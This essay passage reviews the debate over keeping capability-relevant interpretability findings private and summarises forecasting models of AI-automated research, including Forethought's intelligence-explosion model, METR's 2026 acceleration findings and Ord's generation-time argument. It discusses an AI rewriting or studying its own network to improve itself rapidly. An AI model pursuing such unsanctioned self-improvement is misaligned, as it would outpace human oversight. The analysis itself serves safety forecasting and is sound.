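If understanding networks helps people build more capable ones, publishing interpretability research could speed up AI as well as make it safer. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023) supports the research but asks researchers to keep findings private if they could significantly advance AI's capabilities. He suggests sharing them within a network of people at different organisations who promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He accepts that secrecy slows research, and thinks keeping direct work on capabilities private is much more important than keeping interpretability findings private. He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to producing such findings, but would produce them before it had made AI safe.

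RicG went further and proposed that no laboratory should let an AI study its own weights. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) also think it is much safer for people to understand an AI than for the AI to understand itself. They think studying an AI's values is safer than studying its plans, because an AI could use an account of its plans to plan better.

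Mckernon and Shovelain's best evidence that published findings can raise capabilities is Anthropic's work on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it the same way. Two later papers on improving AI models cited this work as a main motivation. But Mckernon and Shovelain thought the analysis of modular addition, RicG's main example of how a network could be turned into code, was too specialised to have direct uses of this kind.

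Some commenters on Soares's post argue for openness. One argues that interpretability depends partly on good tools, and that tools improve when thousands of people use them, report faults and make small changes. He would rather have AI capabilities arrive six months early in a world where everyone can easily look inside their models than have them arrive later without those tools. Others note that plenty of people publish capabilities research anyway, and that if cautious researchers hold back, the fastest progress may come from those who worry least about safety.

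The gains measured so far favour openness, because methods that need no understanding of a network, such as pruning, have saved far more than formulas have. That could change if trial and error becomes more expensive as models get larger, since developers would have more reason to look for improvements in interpretability research. Soares's policy also depends on researchers recognising a dangerous finding before they publish it. The example of induction heads suggests this may be hard, since the original work explained how existing models behave and other researchers found ways to build on it.

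## Forecasting models: how much such rewriting would speed up AI progress

RicG and his critics argued about whether an AI could rewrite itself as code, but they did not calculate how much this would speed up AI progress. Forecasters have since built simple mathematical models of AI systems doing AI research. None of them is about rewriting networks as code, but they show which of its possible benefits would matter.

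### The Forethought model

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, models progress after AI can do all the work of human AI researchers. It holds the stock of chips fixed, so all further progress comes from software. Better software provides more and better automated researchers, who then improve the software again. Three estimates determine how fast this happens in the model.

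The first is the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace every human researcher. That is 900 times as much research labour, but progress would not be 900 times as fast, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts and their experiments still need chips. A standard economic formula gives

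30^0.3 × 30^0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15,

where the first factor comes from the number of researchers and the second from their speed. Surveys of AI researchers imply speed-ups of 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by then.

The second estimate, r, is the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort so far doubles. Software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when some other improvement is equally useful. Each doubling of software therefore doubles the AI workforce. If r is above 1, a doubling of effort more than doubles the workforce, so the next doubling comes sooner and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. In the model,

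next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p measures how much the pace responds to extra labour. The median for p is 0.3, so twice as many researchers make progress about 23 per cent faster. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before. With r at 0.6, it takes 15 per cent more.

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They start from research on image recognition, where software doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They raise this figure to 4 because AI systems become more capable as well as cheaper, then lower it to 1.2, mainly because the number of chips is fixed and improvements get harder to find. These adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, the value above which progress would accelerate, so the model is only weak evidence for acceleration.

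The third estimate is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden put this at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in training efficiency. They assume that training the first AI able to automate research will take about 10^28 arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they estimate that matching the efficiency of human learning would gain 2 to 6 orders of magnitude. They add 4 to 10 more for improvements on human learning, such as more data, better data and freedom from the brain's physical constraints.

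One improvement on their list is close to self-rewriting. An AI could "hard-code knowledge" as explicit rules instead of learning it. They group this with other improvements to the brain's learning algorithm and guess that the whole group would give a 3-fold to 30-fold improvement.

Davidson and Houlden say the limits estimate is especially uncertain and involves a fair amount of guesswork. Some of the gains may overlap, so they cut their upper figure for improvements on human learning from 14 orders of magnitude to 10. They also note that the total would be far larger than any gain seen so far. The biggest measured gain they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

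The limit affects the forecast long before software reaches it, because the model lowers r in equal steps as software improves. r starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 when software is a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress slows from then on.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values and estimated about a 60 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress will happen within one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that at least ten years will. They measure progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of software. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the gain between two models as how many times more computing power the earlier model's team would have needed to match the later model using its own algorithms, given about three months to adapt. Effective compute has been growing roughly tenfold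 a year, so three years of progress means a thousandfold increase.

### What a one-off gain is worth

Replacing part of a network with code makes it cheaper to run once. Comparing that saving with the normal fall in costs shows how much time it is worth. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If rewriting makes a model g times cheaper to run, the same saving would otherwise have taken

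12 × ln g / ln 13 months.

| Gain in running cost (g) | Share of running time replaced, if the code takes no time | Months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.4 |
| 1.33 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 90% | 10.8 |
| 100 | 99% | 21.5 |

The first row roughly matches what Tan and colleagues achieved by replacing four layers of a small language model with formulas, though they lost some accuracy. The second column follows from Amdahl's law.

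The calculation assumes that the rewritten model is as good as the original, that costs keep falling at the same rate, and that rewriting adds to the usual improvements instead of replacing some of them. It also treats the whole fall in cost as technical progress, though some of it may come from cheaper chips or lower profit margins. Most importantly, a company whose model is ten times cheaper to run can serve more customers or run more AI researchers, but it may still need just as much computing to train the next model.

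The Forethought model gives a similar result. It assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so a one-off tenfold gain saves about ten months. Once AI has automated research and progress is eight times as fast, the same gain saves only five or six weeks. One-off gains therefore save less time in a fast takeoff than they would today.

A one-off gain could have a more lasting effect if it did not use up improvements that researchers would otherwise have found. A tenfold cut in running cost would then provide ten times as many AI researchers at every later stage. With p at 0.3, they would make progress about twice as fast. But for a tenfold cut, code would have to replace the parts of a model that account for nine-tenths of its running time, without making the model worse. A 1.1-fold gain would make progress only 3 per cent faster. A one-off gain of any size leaves r unchanged,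 so it can't turn slowing progress into accelerating progress.

### What would change the rate

Rewriting could raise r in two ways, which are easiest to see from the formula for r:

r = λα/β.

Here λ is lower when researchers duplicate more of one another's work, α is the share of software progress that depends on thinking rather than on computing power for experiments, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Their medians are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25, which give an r of 1.2.

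RicG's claim that code is easier to improve than weights implies a lower β. There is little evidence for or against this. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-5's code is readable but very long, and improvements to it might not be much easier to find than improvements to a network.

His claim that an AI could improve itself with "pen and paper" amounts to an α close to 1. The table below shows how this would change the time needed for a millionfold improvement in software. The calculations keep λ and β at their medians, start with software doubling every 11 days, and leave out the limit on how far software can improve.

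| Share that depends on thinking (α) | r | Time for a millionfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 16 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 months |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 2.7 months |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.7 months |

If α is 0.5, a tenfold gain from rewriting, counted as ordinary progress, shortens the 5.5 months to 4.3. Removing the need for experiments shortens them to 1.7. The exact figures depend on guesses, but the comparison shows why RicG's argument requires an AI that can improve itself by thinking alone, not just one that takes less compute to run.

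He also thought that editing code would avoid the need to train new networks. The Forethought model suggests that this may make little difference. In one version, developers have to use some of their software improvements to shorten training runs so that training keeps up with research. The chance of three years of progress in one year is 57 per cent in that version and 56 per cent without the requirement. However, both versions already allow for training time in the initial speed-up, so an AI that never had to retrain might improve faster at first than either version assumes.

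### Are experiments a bottleneck?

The Forethought model assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of computing power, though with diminishing returns. Other researchers expect a harder limit. Davidson and Houlden report that Erdil and Barnett doubt a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of progress in algorithms.

A forum discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation group METR shows how a strict bottleneck would work. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, they could at most double their output. If code output rises by much more than that, either the other work is not a strict bottleneck or much of the extra code is of little use. One participant wrote that easier coding allowed more tests of product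 ideas, but that good ideas turned up about as often as before.

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively estimate that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

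The doubling is uncertain. The estimated factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative. The researchers saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover their analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check it.

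In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), who helped create the Forethought model, concludes that the strictest bottleneck theories are wrong, since progress sped up even though only research labour, not computing power, grew faster. He thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Some algorithms may also work only on larger amounts of hardware, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not discover them. He now considers accelerating progress more likely but says it "could go either way". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

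If METR's estimate is right, ordinary AI assistance has already sped up progress about as much as a very large gain from rewriting would. Doubling the pace of progress for a year adds 12 months of progress, slightly more than a tenfold cut in running cost would. The published findings give no evidence that this speedup required an AI to understand its own network.

### AI systems as interpretability researchers

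Automated researchers might speed up interpretability more than other AI research, if Kokotajlo and colleagues are right that it depends less on computing power. The Forethought formula can be used to estimate how much more. If nine-tenths of progress in interpretability depends on thinking, the same 900-fold increase in labour would make it about 130 times as fast, compared with 15 times for AI software in general.

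But understanding a part of a network takes less computing than replacing it. Tan and colleagues had to run their altered model to find out which layers formulas could replace without ruining it, and Michaud and colleagues had to retrain a model after pruning it. An AI that rewrote a frontier model would need to run tests like these on the full-sized model, and to check whether small errors build up over long tasks. These tests would use chips that the company also needs for all its other work.

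The computing needed to test replacements would probably reduce the speed-up but not eliminate it. Testing a replacement means running a model, which takes far less computing than training one from scratch, and researchers can try methods on small networks first. Retraining after each change would take more computing.

Current AI systems are also well suited to writing replacement code, because a computer can score the results. Language models wrote the programs for Hayes and colleagues' attention heads and translated Goworek and colleagues' Breakout network into Python. People designed both experiments, but AI did much of the work that would otherwise have taken an expert's time.

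METR's tests show how quickly this kind of ability is improving. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models' time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and on coding and optimisation they usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

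The models do worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Interpretability also needs this kind of judgement, because researchers still disagree about what counts as a valid explanation of a network. An AI can't settle that by trying thousands of programs and keeping the highest-scoring one.

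Benchmarks may also exaggerate how well AI systems handle real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. AI may therefore take much longer than the benchmarks suggest to become capable of research projects that last months, such as working out how to divide a large network into replaceable parts.

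### How long each round of improvement takes

An AI that edited its own code might improve itself in hours, while training a new model can take months. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the length of each round of improvement, which he calls the generation time, largely determines how explosive progress can be.

Many models of an intelligence explosion use equations in which progress is continuous. Without a limit on software, these equations can produce a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The curve could describe progress well for a while, though nobody expects infinite intelligence. Ord objects that AI systems improve in steps, because each one has to build or modify its successor before the successor can contribute. If every step takes at least a day, only a finite number of steps can happen before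 any given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so there is no singularity, however large the improvements are.

For a singularity, the rounds have to become shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … must have a finite total,

where T₁ is the length of the first round, T₂ of the second, and so on. Ord gives an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. If AI systems designed faster chips, and each doubling of speed halved the time to the next, the doublings might take two years, one year, six months and so on, which adds up to four years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year also get shorter and shorter, but their total grows without limit. The improvements must add up to an unlimited total as well, but each one can be small.

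This makes it hard to tell from recent data whether an explosion has begun. Growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after is faster than exponential, but it would not produce a singularity even if the pattern continued. METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic is therefore consistent with several different futures.

Ord thinks generation times will probably fall for a while and then reach a minimum. Progress would speed up as they fell, continue at a faster but steady rate, and finally level off. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said AI improving itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. But he warns that even a tenfold speedup would be dangerous, because a decade of progress would happen every year.

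In Ord's analysis, rewriting networks as code would matter most if it replaced a slow round of improvement with a fast one. He lists rounds that range from decades for a new chip-making method, to months for training a model, to seconds for changing a scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. He expects the fastest rounds to stop producing gains quickly if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Editing code would probably have the same problem if most of the system's ability remained in trained weights.

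To match current progress, taken here as a 13-fold yearly fall in cost, an AI that edited its code once a day would have to make itself about 0.7 per cent cheaper to run every day for a year, with no loss of ability. If code had replaced only the parts of the AI that took up nine-tenths of its original running time, speeding up that code could make the AI at most ten times cheaper, so it could not keep up that rate for the whole year.
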